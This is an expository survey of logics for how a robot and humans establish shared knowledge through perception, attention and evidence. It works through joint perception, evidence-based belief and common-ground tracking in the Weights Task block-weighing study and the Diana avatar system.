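A robot can compute which observation atoms are true from the layout of the room. *Agents that look at one another* (Balbiani, Gasquet and Schwarzentruber, 2013) places agents at points in space and gives each a direction. In the plane, an agent sees everything in the half-plane in front of it. The basic formula a ▷ b means "a sees b". Agent a cannot tell two layouts apart if they differ only in the positions and directions of other agents that are outside its field of view in both.

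Balbiani and colleagues list the simplifications: agents see through one another and infinitely far, never miss what is in view, and can tell exactly which way any visible agent is facing. As long as nobody sends messages, agent a must see b to know that b sees c.

Gasquet, Goranko and Schwarzentruber (2014), in *Big Brother Logic*, replace the half-planes with cameras that stay in one place, turn, and have a limited angle of view. An object counts as a camera that sees nothing. Everyone knows where all the cameras are, so an agent is unsure only about the directions of those it cannot see. Assuming known positions suits a robot at a table, which can remember where it last saw the scale. It also means that a can know that b sees c just by seeing b and which way b faces, whereas in the half-plane logic a must see c as well.

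In a small example, the human is at (0, 0), the robot at (4, 0), the scale at (2, 1) and a laptop at (0, −1). Both the human and the robot see 45° to either side of the direction they face. The robot faces the human, and the scale is about 27° off that line and the laptop about 14°, so it sees all three. What the human sees depends on which way she turns. From her position, the robot is at 0°, the scale at about 27° and the laptop at −90°.

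| Human faces | Her field of view | She sees | Does r know whether she sees the scale? | Does she know whether r sees the scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (the robot) | −45° to 45° | robot, scale | yes: she does | yes: it does |
| 60° | 15° to 105° | scale | yes: she does | no |
| −90° (the laptop) | −135° to −45° | laptop | yes: she does not | no |

In the middle row, the robot sees the human and her direction, so in every layout it considers possible, she faces 60° and the scale s is in her view. K_r(h ▷ s) is therefore true. She cannot see the robot, so she considers layouts possible in which its camera points at the wall, and K_h(r ▷ s) is false. The robot can work this out too, so it knows that she may be surprised if it comments on the result.

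In the top row, the human and the robot each see the other and the scale. Call this condition J. In every layout the human considers possible, she still sees the robot and the scale, and the robot still faces her and the scale, so J still holds. The same is true of every layout the robot considers possible. J therefore implies that both know J, and by the induction rule J is common knowledge. Gasquet and colleagues likewise note that when two cameras see each other, it is common knowledge between them that they do.

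The framework can also include obstacles. A camera cannot see a point if the line between them crosses the side of an obstacle. A small box centred at (3, 0.5) recreates the blocked-camera scene, because it blocks the robot's view of the scale but not its view of the human.

Agents can learn something about views they cannot check. If the robot sees two blocks with a lamp directly between them, it knows that anyone who has both blocks in view also has the lamp in view, even if the robot cannot see that person.

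The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of where someone is facing. If the human in the middle row really faces 75°, her field of view starts at 30° and she does not see the scale. An error of 15° is enough to give the robot a false belief about what she knows. The geometry also establishes only that she sees the scale, so the robot must still assume that she can read it from there.

### When seeing is joint

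In joint perception, several agents see the same thing, and it is open to all of them that they do. In the top and middle rows of the table, the human and the robot both see the scale, but they perceive it jointly only in the top row.

A one-way screen illustrates the difference. The robot stands behind the screen and sees the human and the scale through it. The human sees the scale and a mirror. The pans are level, so "h sees b and r sees b" is true, and both know b. But for all the human knows, nothing behind the mirror can see the scale, in which case the robot would not know whether it balances. K_h K_r b is therefore false, and their knowledge of b is mutual but not common.

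Zhu and colleagues' analysis of the Weights Task infers co-attention, and then collective perceptual evidence, from the fact that each of three participants sees that the scale balances. This inference fails in the case with the screen, but its conclusion is plausible for their video because the students sit at one table in full view of each other. The inference is invalid as a rule for a robot, and it does not fit the paper's own definition of collective evidence, which requires the fact to hold along every chain of the members' relations.

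Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy set a stricter condition for jointly perceived objects. The human must know that the avatar perceives the object, and the avatar must know that the human does. The one-way screen case does not meet this condition. Suppose, however, that the human and the robot are in separate rooms, each watching the scale through a window and secretly watching the other on a hidden camera. Both requirements are now met, yet each thinks the other does not know it is watching. Requiring one more order of knowledge would only call for a more elaborate counterexample, as it did with Ann, Bob and the newspaper.

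As with common knowledge, the better definition refers to itself. An event J is a joint perception of b if, whenever J happens, each party sees both that b and that J is happening:

J → S_h(b ∧ J) ∧ S_r(b ∧ J)

Given "seeing is believing", J implies that both agents believe b and J. It follows by the induction rule for belief that b is common belief. The definition is not satisfied when the screen is in place, because the human does not see J.

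The definition requires the person to see that the robot sees that she sees that it sees the scale, and so on, and people may not see anything like this. Schiffer could reply, about knowledge, that most of it is implicit. That reply is weaker for perception, because it is odd to say that someone perceives what has never entered her awareness. It may be more accurate to say that she sees the robot's face, the scale and where she and the robot are looking, and that this gives her reason to believe the rest. A robot can test for mutual gaze and a shared target, and store the result as one fact.

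Lorini, Tummolini and Herzig (2005), in *Establishing Mutual Beliefs by Joint Attention*, formalise how an event becomes public. They object that terms like "public event" and "public announcement" usually just refer to whatever creates mutual belief, leaving the processes behind it unexplained. Plaza's announcements fit this description, since the modeller stipulates that everyone hears them. Lorini and colleagues start their account of how mutual belief forms with agents who can perceive and reason about each other's epistemic activities. For example, looking at a scale changes what someone knows, and others can see her looking.

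They use a version of propositional dynamic logic, in which [α]φ means that φ is true after every way of carrying out action α. Their version adds a converse operator, which runs an action backwards. If α⁻ is the converse of α and ⊤ is any formula that is always true, then ⟨α⁻⟩⊤ means that the present situation could have resulted from α. This makes it possible to express beliefs about the human's glance. If "look" is her glance at the scale, B_r⟨look⁻⟩⊤ means that the robot believes the present situation could have resulted from her looking.

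For the weighing, the useful conditions would be that each party has looked at the scale, that each has seen the other do so, and that both could see this exchange of looks. These conditions are more practical than stipulating a public event because, if common belief fails to form, the robot can check which one was missing. If the human could not see the robot, it can move into her view without having to repeat the result.

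*Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases* (Lorini and Romero, 2019) takes a related approach to physical actions. Each agent has a base of explicit beliefs, and an action changes both the environment and the agents' beliefs, depending on how they jointly perceive it. Lorini and Romero apply this to a human and a robot who hold beliefs about each other's beliefs.

Psychologists use "joint attention" for several things. Siposova and Carpenter (2019), in *A new look at joint attention and common knowledge*, sort them into four levels (monitoring, common, mutual and shared attention), each with a matching level of common knowledge. The robot behind the screen is only monitoring the human. Monitoring is enough for it to avoid telling her what she has already seen, but not for it to say "so now we know the blue one" and expect her to understand.

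Joint attention does not have to be visual. *The Nature of Joint Attention* warns that focusing narrowly on vision leads to misjudgements of deaf and blind people's abilities, and examines what the other senses contribute. If the scale clicked as it settled, a blind user and a robot could attend to the result together, provided the user could tell that the robot had heard the click.

### Looking without noticing

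In the geometric logics, agents never miss what is in view. Zhu and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption about people. In one sequence, a participant puts the red block on the scale while the other two look at a laptop. When one of those two looks up, Zhu and colleagues count all three participants as observing where the block is, although according to the caption for that moment, the third is still looking at the laptop.

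People can look straight at something and miss it. Simons and Chabris asked viewers of a video to count how often the players in white passed a basketball. Someone in a gorilla costume walked through the middle of the group, and about half the viewers did not notice, even though a gaze detector would have recorded them looking right at the gorilla.

The model therefore needs to represent attention separately. An early logic by Van Ditmarsch, Herzig and colleagues, presented in *Listen to me! Public announcements to agents that pay attention* (2013), has agents attend either to everything or to nothing. Gaia Belardinelli and Thomas Bolander let attention be selective in *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents*. Their atom h_a p means that agent a is paying attention to whether p, and people can be wrong about what they are attending to.

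They apply the model to the gorilla video. Let p mean that the players make 15 passes and g that a gorilla crosses the scene. Ann and Bob watch the video together. Bob has seen it before, so he knows both facts, and he knows that Ann will attend only to the passes. Ann believes that both of them are attending to everything and that neither knows anything yet. She considers four worlds possible, one for each combination of truth values of p and g.

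The video reveals p and g at the same time. Each event in the event model specifies which of these facts come out and who attends to them. Two rules determine the links for agent a from an event e to an event f:

- *Attentiveness*: if a attends to a fact in e, then in f that fact comes out and a attends to it.
- *Inertia*: if a does not attend to a fact in e, then that fact does not come out in f.

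In the actual event, Ann attends to p but not to g, so her links lead only to events that reveal p but not g. The product update removes the worlds where p is false, leaving her with two worlds, one with a gorilla and one without. She believes that there were 15 passes and has no opinion about a gorilla. She also wrongly believes that Bob has no opinion about it.

Ann's lack of an opinion is odd, though, because she still believes that she was attending to whether there was a gorilla. Real viewers generally do have an opinion, and often believe that what they did not notice did not happen. Belardinelli and Bolander therefore replace inertia with a rule called *defaulting*. If agent a does not attend to a fact in e, then f contains a's default value for that fact. Ann's default is that there is no gorilla, so only the world with 15 passes and no gorilla remains, and B_Ann ¬g is true. Defaults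 can be correct, as when a viewer assumes without looking that the players are wearing shoes. A default can also be neutral, in which case the agent keeps her earlier opinion.

The choice of rule affects what a robot should do. Suppose the human is watching the pans so closely that she does not notice a cable touching the beam. Under inertia, she has no opinion about whether anything is touching it, and she might check before writing down the result. Under defaulting, she believes that nothing is touching it, so she will not check, and the robot should speak up. The doctor who missed the fire is in the same position as Ann, and defaulting gives her the false belief that there is no fire.

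The robot also has to know which default a person has. The model treats everyone's defaults as common knowledge, which simplifies it but is unlikely to hold in practice. A technician who has had trouble with cables before may well have a different default from a student. The models also leave out noise, so anyone who attends to a fact learns its true value. They can represent what people miss, but not a person who attends closely to the scale and misreads it, a case the veridicality axiom also excludes for the same reason.

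The event models are large when written out in full. Two agents and two facts require 25 events, and three agents and five facts would require 59,049. Belardinelli and Bolander also provide a language for stating the rules themselves, in which the length of a description grows only in proportion to the number of agents and facts.

Their models cover attention to basic facts. Later work extends attention to any formula, including formulas about other agents, by using conditional links like those in Bolander's treatment of Sally and Anne. An agent can then attend to the scale without attending to whether anyone else is watching it. This matters because joint perception can fail even when no screen blocks the view. The human may have the robot in full view and still be too absorbed in the pans to notice that the robot is also watching them.

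## Perception as evidence for belief

A robot that treats every camera reading as true can rule out every possible world, as happened when its classifier labelled the green block "blue". If it ignores every reading that might be wrong, it learns nothing. A reading should therefore count as evidence for a belief without settling it, and the robot should be able to keep two conflicting readings until it finds out which to drop.

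Zhu and colleagues reached a similar view when they moved from VoxWorld's simulated blocks to video of people weighing real ones. They took their formalism from the logicians Johan van Benthem and Eric Pacuit.

### Evidence models

The basic idea, from van Benthem and Pacuit (2011), in *Dynamic Logics of Evidence-Based Belief*, is to record each piece of evidence as a set of worlds, one of which is supposed to be the actual one. An evidence model is a triple M = (W, E, V), where W and V are the same as in a Kripke model. E links each world w to the sets of worlds that the agent has as evidence there, and E(w) is the collection of those sets. (E stands for "evidence" here, not "everyone knows".)

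No piece of evidence can be the empty set, so no single piece contradicts itself. The set of all worlds always counts as evidence, because the agent knows the range of possibilities. Evidence is otherwise almost unrestricted. A piece of evidence need not contain the actual world, the agent need not know which pieces are reliable, and two pieces can have no worlds in common.

The agent has evidence for φ, written [E]φ, if φ is true throughout at least one of its evidence sets. Belief depends on all the evidence together. A collection of sets has the *finite intersection property* if any finite number of its members have at least one world in common. It is maximal if adding any other piece of the agent's evidence would destroy that property. Belief then has this rule:

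[B]φ is true at w if and only if, for every maximal collection of evidence at w with the finite intersection property, φ is true at every world that belongs to all the sets in the collection.

The agent combines its evidence in every consistent way, adding to each combination until any further piece of evidence would contradict it, and believes only what all the combinations support.

Suppose the robot knows that the red block weighs 10 grams and wants to know the weight of the blue one. There are five worlds, one for each weight from 10 to 50 grams. Besides the set of all five, the robot has three pieces of evidence.

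| Source | Report | Worlds (blue's weight in grams) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | red and blue balance | 10 |
| Human, after lifting both | blue is heavier than red | 20, 30, 40, 50 |
| Force sensor in the gripper | blue weighs less than 25 grams | 10, 20 |

The camera's set and the human's set have no world in common, so no consistent collection contains both. There are therefore two maximal consistent collections. One contains the camera's set, the force sensor's set and the set of all worlds, and the only world in all three sets is the 10-gram world. The other contains the human's set instead of the camera's, and the only world in all three of its sets is the 20-gram world. The robot therefore believes that the blue block weighs 10 or 20 grams, but has no belief about which. Its beliefs are consistent even though it has evidence that the block weighs 10 grams and evidence that it doesn't.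 If the robot had instead deleted the worlds ruled out by the camera's report and then those ruled out by the human's, no worlds would have been left.

Pieces of evidence do not combine automatically. Van Benthem and Pacuit treat combining them as a step the agent has to carry out. For example, the robot has evidence that the block weighs more than 10 grams and evidence that it weighs less than 25, but no single piece of evidence that it weighs 20.

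This kind of belief is very cautious. Van Benthem and Pacuit prove that a single piece of evidence against φ prevents belief in φ, which is a serious drawback for a robot with noisy sensors. If the camera reads the pans as level ninety-nine times and as tipped once, the one misreading prevents the robot from believing that they are level. Repeating the weighing doesn't help, because every reading of "level" gives the same set of worlds, and E(w) contains that set only once.

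A bolder rule would let the agent believe whatever at least one maximal collection supports, but the robot would then believe both that the blue block weighs 10 grams and that it weighs 20. Van Benthem and Pacuit suggest looking for rules between these extremes and ranking evidence by reliability. A robot needs such a ranking, which its designers can supply by measuring how often each sensor is wrong.

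Belief can even become inconsistent when there are infinitely many worlds, according to *Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures* (2017). Suppose an agent has evidence that a number is at least 1, at least 2, at least 3 and so on without end. Any finite set of these pieces of evidence is consistent, but no number satisfies them all. The weighing task has only 3,125 worlds, so the problem doesn't arise there.

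Evidence also partly answers Herzig's question about where a plausibility ranking comes from. Van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit (2013), in *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures*, rank a world v at least as high as w if every piece of evidence that contains w also contains v. In the example, the 20-gram world ranks above the 30-gram world, because every set that contains 30 also contains 20, and the force sensor's set contains only 20. The 10-gram and 20-gram worlds are not comparable, since each belongs to a set that excludes the other. No world ranks above either of them, so the robot believes what is true at both, as before. The robot can work out this ranking from its own sensor records, but to work out the human's, it would have to know what evidence she has.

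### Adding and removing evidence

A public announcement treats its source as infallible. Van Benthem and Pacuit break it down into three steps: adding φ as evidence, removing any evidence for ¬φ, and building φ into every remaining piece of evidence. They also study weaker operations that keep all the worlds. The table applies four operations to the example, where φ is "the blue block weighs 10 grams".

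| Operation | Effect on the example | Belief about the weight afterwards | Could the robot later come to believe 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public announcement of φ | deletes the other four worlds | 10 | no |
| Adding φ as evidence | none, because the camera has already supplied this set | 10 or 20 | yes |
| Removing evidence for ¬φ | drops the human's report | 10 | yes |
| Upgrading φ | adds the 10-gram world to every set, and φ as a set of its own | 10 | yes |

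Only evidence addition lets the robot record a report without deciding whether to trust it. The added report must be true in at least one world, whereas a public announcement must be true in the actual world.

Removing evidence lets the robot revise its beliefs, but the operation selects evidence by what it supports, not by its source. Suppose one sensor indicates that a block weighs at most 20 grams and another indicates that it weighs at least 20 grams. Together they make the robot believe that the block weighs exactly 20 grams. Neither reading alone is evidence for that belief, so removing all the evidence for "exactly 20 grams" removes nothing and the belief survives. A robot that discovers dirt on its camera needs to discard everything the camera reported, so it must record where its evidence came from. Van Benthem and Pacuit say that keeping such a record is possible but do not develop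 the idea.

### The Weights Task

Khebour, Brutti and colleagues (2024), in *When Text and Speech are Not Enough*, recorded ten groups of three students doing the Weights Task. Each group sits at a table with a balance scale, a worksheet, a computer for entering answers, and five blocks of different colours and sizes. The students know that one block weighs 10 grams and use the scale to find the weights of the other four. They put each block on the worksheet in the cell for its weight.

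They then get a sixth block and have to deduce its weight from the pattern in the first five, without using the scale. The pattern is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Finally, they predict the weight of another block that isn't there and explain their answer. The sessions lasted between 9 and 34 minutes. The recordings include body positions from depth cameras, but the tracking software gives a person a new identity if it loses them and finds them again. A robot that relied on it could wrongly conclude that one student had seen what another saw.

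All the groups found the right weights, so researchers know where each group's common ground should end up. The students also speak, point, look and move blocks, which gives a model several kinds of evidence to combine. But everyone can see almost everything that happens. Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) say in *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* that this limits what the task can show about how people negotiate their beliefs. A model that wrongly assumes everyone has seen everything will usually give the right answer on this task.

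### Questions, evidence and facts

Zhu and colleagues distinguish perceptual evidence, E^P, from inferential evidence, E^I, which an agent derives from what is already in the common ground. Perceptual evidence can be misleading, so [E^P]φ does not imply φ. They connect evidence to events and beliefs with four rules:

- *Update with evidence*: when someone announces a proposition, there is evidence for what the announcement conveys.
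- *Update with belief*: if there is already evidence for a proposition, announcing it produces belief.
- *Seeing provides evidence*: an agent who sees an action that results in φ has perceptual evidence for φ.
- *Non-contradictory evidence provides belief*: an agent with several pieces of evidence for φ that do not contradict each other believes φ.

The last rule is looser than van Benthem and Pacuit's definition of belief. If it requires only some of the evidence to be consistent, it amounts to the bolder rule and has the same risk of contradictory beliefs.

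The common ground itself has three stores, which Zhu and colleagues adapt from the linguist Jonathan Ginzburg's model of dialogue:

- The **QBank** holds questions that the group must answer to complete the task. It starts with 25 yes/no questions, one for each of the five possible weights of each block.
- The **EBank** holds propositions for which there is some evidence.
- The **FBank** holds propositions that all the participants believe.

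A statement puts a proposition into the EBank. If someone else then accepts it, it moves to the FBank.

### The balanced scale

In the scene that Zhu and colleagues analyse, the group already accepts that the red block weighs 10 grams. Participant 1 puts the red block on one pan and the blue block on the other, and the pans balance. Participant 3 says, "It seems pretty balanced," and Participant 1 says, "Yeah." Participant 2 says nothing but leans in towards the table. The accompanying table shows what the three stores contain about the red and blue blocks.

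| Moment | QBank | EBank | FBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pans come level | blue = 10? 20? 30? 40? 50? | | red = 10 |
| "It seems pretty balanced" | the same five questions | red = blue | red = 10 |
| "Yeah" | the same five questions | | red = 10, red = blue |
| Inference | | | red = 10, red = blue, blue = 10 |

Nobody has yet mentioned the blue block's weight. Participant 1's next remark, that they now know this block is ten as well, confirms the inference.

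Treating "pretty balanced" as an exact equation is safe in this task, because the weights come in steps of 10 grams.

Zhu and colleagues give a second account of the scene, in which the EBank changes as soon as the participants see the level pans. In the account that the table follows, it changes only when Participant 3 speaks. When a group works in silence, a robot that updates the EBank only from statements may tell people a result they have all just seen. If seeing is enough to update it, the robot may treat a result as raised for discussion when nobody has mentioned it. It would be better to record what each person has seen separately from what someone has raised with the group.

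### True statements and fallible ones

Zhu and colleagues model a statement of φ by deleting the worlds where φ is false and restricting every evidence set to the worlds that remain. This works when φ is true, but Participant 3 is only reporting how the scale looks to him. If the blue block had weighed 20 grams and he had missed a slight tip, deleting the worlds where his statement is false would have removed the actual world.

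Deleting worlds also removes the difference between the EBank and the FBank. After Participant 3's remark, red = blue would be true in every remaining world. Zhu and colleagues treat a proposition as known when it is true in every world, so all three participants would already know that the blocks weigh the same. "Yeah" would add no information, and a doubt could not restore the deleted worlds.

Van Benthem and Pacuit's evidence addition suits the EBank better, since it records the remark and keeps every world. But it doesn't explain what "Yeah" contributes either. A listener with no evidence to the contrary believes that red = blue as soon as the remark becomes part of his evidence, and "Yeah" only adds the same set of worlds again. The move from the EBank to the FBank is therefore easier to understand as acceptance in Stalnaker's sense, where the group agrees to treat what someone has proposed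 as true.

*Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue* (Khebour, Lai and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that keeps, for each block, a list of possible weights and a record of the evidence for and against them. A statement only adds evidence until someone accepts it, at which point the program removes the weights that are inconsistent with what the group has accepted. When one possible weight is left, it goes into the FBank. A false statement therefore does no lasting damage unless someone agrees with it. The rules provide no way to restore a removed weight, so the program could not follow a group that agreed on a wrong answer and later corrected it.

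Khebour and colleagues also discuss a conversation in which Participant 3 says that the red and blue blocks look "fairly equal" and Participant 1 answers, "yeah, I suppose". Participant 3 then says that both weigh 10 grams, and Participant 1 replies, "wait, let's see". Khebour and colleagues treat this reply as doubt, so the claim that both blocks weigh 10 grams stays in the EBank. But when they use the same conversation to explain the program's rules, blue = 10 enters the FBank as soon as the group accepts red = blue, because the group already knows that red = 10.

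The two treatments conflict because the rules assume that people accept everything that follows from what they already accept, whereas Participant 1 evidently wants to check first. Zhu and colleagues make the same assumption when they move blue = 10 straight to the FBank. They acknowledge that this treats inference as equal to direct perception, and that other versions of the model might not. A robot could put its inferences in the EBank and wait for someone to confirm them, as Participant 1 does in the balanced-scale scene.

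### Gaze and silence

Like "seeing is believing", the rule that seeing provides evidence does not cover someone who misreads the scale. It assigns that person no evidence, even though the model allows perceptual evidence to be false. A robot can avoid this problem for its own sensors by entering each reading directly as perceptual evidence, without first classifying it as something it sees.

Each member of a group can have evidence for φ without the group having collective evidence for it, as in the one-way screen example. Zhu and colleagues' definition of collective evidence requires φ to be true at the end of every chain of evidence links. This is technically flawed because an evidence link leads from a world to a *set* of worlds, which leaves no single world from which to continue the chain. In the fixed-point form, which avoids this problem, a group has collective evidence for φ if every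 member has a piece of evidence for "φ is true and we have collective evidence for φ".

Van Benthem and Pacuit leave group evidence as an open question and sketch several options. A group's evidence could include every piece that any member has, only the pieces that all members have, or whatever results from combining the members' evidence. The second option seems closest to common ground but does not guarantee it, because two people can have the same evidence without either knowing that the other has it.

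Most of their models also give an agent the same evidence in every world, so they can't represent uncertainty about what evidence someone has. If the robot doesn't know whether the human looked up from her laptop, her evidence has to differ between worlds, including the sight of the level pans only in those where she looked.

Zhu and colleagues assume that people observe whatever they look at. They say that a model that did not assume people pay close attention would weaken this assumption. The robot could then treat a glance at the scale as evidence that someone has observed it, and look for further signs before relying on that evidence.

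They also treat Participant 2's silence as agreement. He is taking part in the task and raises no objection, so they infer that he has no evidence against what the others have said, and therefore that he believes it. If he saw the level pans, he has evidence of his own, and his silence matters only as a sign that he has no evidence to the contrary. If he missed them, he has only Participant 3's statement to rely on, and his silence would have to show that he trusts it.

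He may have leaned in to check a claim he wasn't sure of, since Zhu and colleagues describe him as taking a closer look at the scale after hearing the other two. Clark and Brennan would count his continued attention as evidence that he understood the remark, but he could understand it without agreeing. Zhu and colleagues accept that silence need not mean agreement, and that other models may require everyone to accept a proposition explicitly before it enters the FBank.

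Asking three people to say "yes" after every weighing would soon tire them. Khebour and colleagues suggest giving each speaker separate stores, so that an agent can notice when only part of the group has reached a belief. The robot could then record that Participants 1 and 3 have accepted red = blue and that Participant 2 has said nothing. It could check with him before the group uses the blue block to weigh the green one.

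## How speech, gesture and action update a shared record

In the Weights Task models, the shared record holds complete propositions such as red = blue, but people weighing blocks seldom talk that way. They say "that one", point, or push a block across the table. *MM-Conv* (2026) collects 6.7 hours of conversation between pairs of people in virtual rooms, and *A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation* (2026) reports that 49% of its 4,211 references to objects are expressions like "it" and "that one". The figure is 69% for the conversation partner, who mostly responds to things the main speaker has already brought up. To follow such talk, a robot needs a record of which objects are in view and which have just come up, and rules for how each word, gesture and action changes that record.

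### Diana's record

Diana, the avatar in VoxWorld, has a record of this kind. Recognition software picks up the user's speech and gestures, and a game engine shows Diana handling virtual blocks, cups and plates. Each object has a description of what an agent can do with it and in which position. For example, a cup can hold things when upright and roll when on its side. Diana's movements also show the user how she interpreted an instruction, so the user can catch a misunderstanding early.

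Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy call the record a common ground structure. It has five parts:

- the communicative act, which is what an agent has just said, gestured, or both
- the agents taking part
- the beliefs they share
- the objects and relations they jointly perceive
- the space they both occupy

In *The Role of Embodiment and Simulation in Evaluating HCI*, Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy also allow a communicative act to include facial expression, gaze and physical action.

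They model the structure as a state monad, a device from functional programming with the type State → (α × State). This is a function that takes the current record and returns a value of some type α, such as the block that "it" refers to, along with an updated record. Each word or gesture applies one such function, and the next starts from the updated record.

An agent's utterances update the shared beliefs by public announcement. If the user says "You see it", the shared beliefs now include that the user knows Diana perceives the block. Objects that come into view update the set of perceived objects through what Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy call public perception. They introduce it by analogy with public announcement, and it relies on the same assumption that nobody misses anything. This assumption is reasonable for a small scene on a screen, but not for a real table.

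### From a pointing finger to a grab

Suppose the human, a1, wants Diana, a2, to pick up a purple block, b1. In slightly simplified notation, the program gets from the gestures to the action like this:

1. The human points and says "that". The program extends a ray from the pointing hand and takes the object at its end, b1, as the referent of the gesture.
2. The word and the gesture coincide, so the program gives them the same referent. "That" alone could have meant any block.
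3. The program stores the result as λk.k(b1), the function that takes any k and applies it to b1. Here k is a *continuation*. It stands for whatever the human goes on to ask for.
4. The human makes a grabbing gesture, which means λx.Grab(a2, x): Diana grabs x, with x still open.
5. Applying the function from step 3 to the one from step 4 puts b1 in the open place and gives Grab(a2, b1).

Leaving parts of an instruction open lets people spread it over several gestures. A user can point to the purple block, make a moving gesture, and point to the red block. Pointing can pick out either an object or a location, so once Diana has an object to move, she can take the next pointing gesture as indicating the destination.

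Step 1 is the least reliable, because a hand often points at more than one thing. This is why Diana picked up the yellow block when the user meant the white one. An event model would have represented what she knew better, using two events, "he means yellow" and "he means white", that only the user can tell apart. After the update, Diana would know that the user knows which block he means, and she could ask him.

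Instead, Diana acts and waits for a correction. When the user says, "No, the white one," the program performs three operations. *Undo* turns the completed instruction grab(yellow) back into one with an open place. *Rewind* restores the record from before the mistake. *Reassign* fills the place with the white block, giving grab(white). The wording of a correction determines which place it fills. If Diana is putting the yellow block on a blue one and the user says "on the white one", she changes the destination. If he says only "the white one", she puts the yellow block down and puts the white block on the blue one.

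Rewinding restores an earlier record that still contains possibilities an agent has since ruled out, which product update cannot bring back. But this works well only when the correction comes straight away. If the human realises three weighings later that the robot used the wrong block, restoring the record from before the mistake would also throw out every sound result since.

### What a point reveals about the pointer

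Pointing at an object can also show onlookers what the pointer knows. Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of Multimodal Referring Strategies Under Common Ground*, trace this through short videos of the embodied agent Diana at a table. The viewer first sees only the scene, then a circle appears around one object. The viewer now knows that this object is the target, but not whether Diana knows. When Diana points to it, the viewer learns that she does. K_h K_a t is then true, where h is the viewer, a is Diana and t means "this object is the target".

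By mentioning the knife, she also shows that she perceives it. Referring to "the other" red block shows that she can tell two similar blocks apart, and saying "this" while pointing shows that she distinguishes the near part of the table from the far part.

The inference to K_h K_a t is safe in the videos because the program always makes Diana indicate the circled object. A person may point at random, so if the robot asks which block is heaviest and the human points to the purple one, the robot learns her answer, but she may have guessed it. K_h K_a t also does not make the target common knowledge.

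### An experiment with 1,500 scenes

Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky tested whether such details affect how natural a reference seems. In 1,500 simulated scenes, Diana indicated a circled object by pointing, describing it ("the red block in front of the knife"), or doing both ("that red block in front of the knife", with a point). Eight crowd workers rated how natural each reference seemed from 1 to 5. They clearly preferred speech and pointing together.

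A small neural network then learned to predict the ratings from different sets of inputs. The raw features were facts about how the program had produced the video, such as the target, its distance from Diana, and whether she spoke or pointed. Each formal feature was a yes/no input for one thing the reference revealed about Diana, such as "Diana knows that these two blocks are distinct". Some versions also used sentence vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the wording. A prediction counted as correct if it fell in the right fifth of the distribution of ratings.

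| Inputs | All references | Speech only | Speech and pointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features | 0.676 | 0.747 | 0.601 |
| Raw features and sentence vectors | 0.643 | 0.633 | 0.584 |
| Raw and formal features | 0.721 | 0.747 | 0.601 |
| Formal features only | 0.747 | 0.799 | 0.617 |

The formal features alone gave the best results in every column. Adding sentence vectors made the results worse, probably because "the red block" and "that red block" have nearly the same vector, although only the second comes with a pointing gesture and tends to get a high rating.

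For references that combined speech and pointing, however, the formal features added less than two percentage points, well within the variation between test runs (a standard deviation of 5.5 points). Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky's explanation is that a pointing gesture contributes roughly the same information every time, so most of the difference between good and bad references comes from the words.

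This is decent evidence that the formal features pick out distinctions that matter to people, but very little evidence for the logic. The network never updates a model or derives one belief from another. Its input is a row of ones and zeros, and it would do exactly as well if the feature labelled "Diana knows that near differs from far" were relabelled "Diana said 'this' while pointing". The circle also showed the raters the target in advance, so they never had to work out which object Diana meant, and a reference they found natural could still send a listener to the wrong block.

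### Event models from verbs

VoxWorld gets its events from a game engine, but a robot watching people has to build them from what it sees and hears. Pustejovsky and Zhu derive *lexical event models* from verb meanings. These models start from descriptions of what each person says, gestures, does and looks at. For an action, the verb's dictionary entry gives a pre-state, a post-state and the process between them.

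Bolander's event for Anne moving the marble can happen no matter where the marble is, but Pustejovsky and Zhu's version has the precondition that the marble is in the basket and not in the box. Someone who didn't know where the marble was and sees Anne move it out of the basket can therefore rule out every world where it had been somewhere else.

The model also adds an agent and an audience to each public action. The agent knows that the action has happened, and an audience that sees it believes that it has. For anyone who does not see it, Pustejovsky and Zhu use Bolander's conditional links, so that person believes nothing happened. Two new rules, which join "seeing is believing", sum up the consequences:

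- *Acting is believing*: if a does φ, then B_a φ.
- *Saying is believing*: if a states φ, then B_a φ.

### The participant who missed a weighing

Pustejovsky and Zhu apply the rules to a scene from the Weights Task. All three participants know that the red block weighs 10 grams.

| Weighing | Left pan | Right pan | Who watches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | green | red, blue | Participants 1 and 2 | green = red + blue |
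| Second | blue | red | all three | blue = red |
| Third | purple | red, green | all three | purple = red + green |

During the first weighing, Participant 3 is looking at a laptop. After the third, Participant 1 says that the purple block weighs 30 grams, and Participant 3 says that it doesn't.

Participants 1 and 2 can work out that blue weighs 10 grams, green 20 and purple 30. Participant 3 does not have the first equation. He knows that purple weighs 10 grams more than green, but from what he has seen on the scale, green could weigh anything from 10 to 40 grams and purple anything from 20 to 50.

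This explains why he can't confirm the answer. Pustejovsky and Zhu also say that he has a false belief about the purple block, but that doesn't follow. Thirty grams is one of the weights he should still consider possible, so the model predicts that he would ask "How do you know?" rather than say "No, it isn't". To deny it, he needs another belief, such as a wrong guess about the green block's weight based on its size.

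The extra step seems to come from a misplaced negation. "Participant 3 does not see that the weighing happens" is ¬S_3 φ, but for the first action Pustejovsky and Zhu write S_3 ¬φ, which means he sees that it does not happen. By "seeing is believing", he then believes that it did not happen. Under the inertia principle, he may well believe that nobody weighed anything while he was busy, but that mistaken belief is about an event and gives him no opinion about what the green block weighs.

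The participant looking at a laptop may still have heard Participant 2 say that the scale was balanced. He would then have known that something balanced, but not which blocks were on the pans. A robot should therefore track what each person hears separately from what they see. It could help him most by telling him that green balanced red and blue, since repeating that purple weighs thirty gives him no reason to believe it.

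### Lies, guesses and slips

"Saying is believing" and "acting is believing" work well for cooperative people who make no mistakes. Each fails in ordinary ways.

| What the human does | What the rules give | What she actually believes |
|---|---|---|
| Says "blue weighs ten" to mislead the robot | blue weighs ten | blue weighs twenty |
| Says "purple's thirty" as a guess | purple weighs thirty | nothing definite |
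| Says "blue" when she means green | a belief about blue | the same thing about green |
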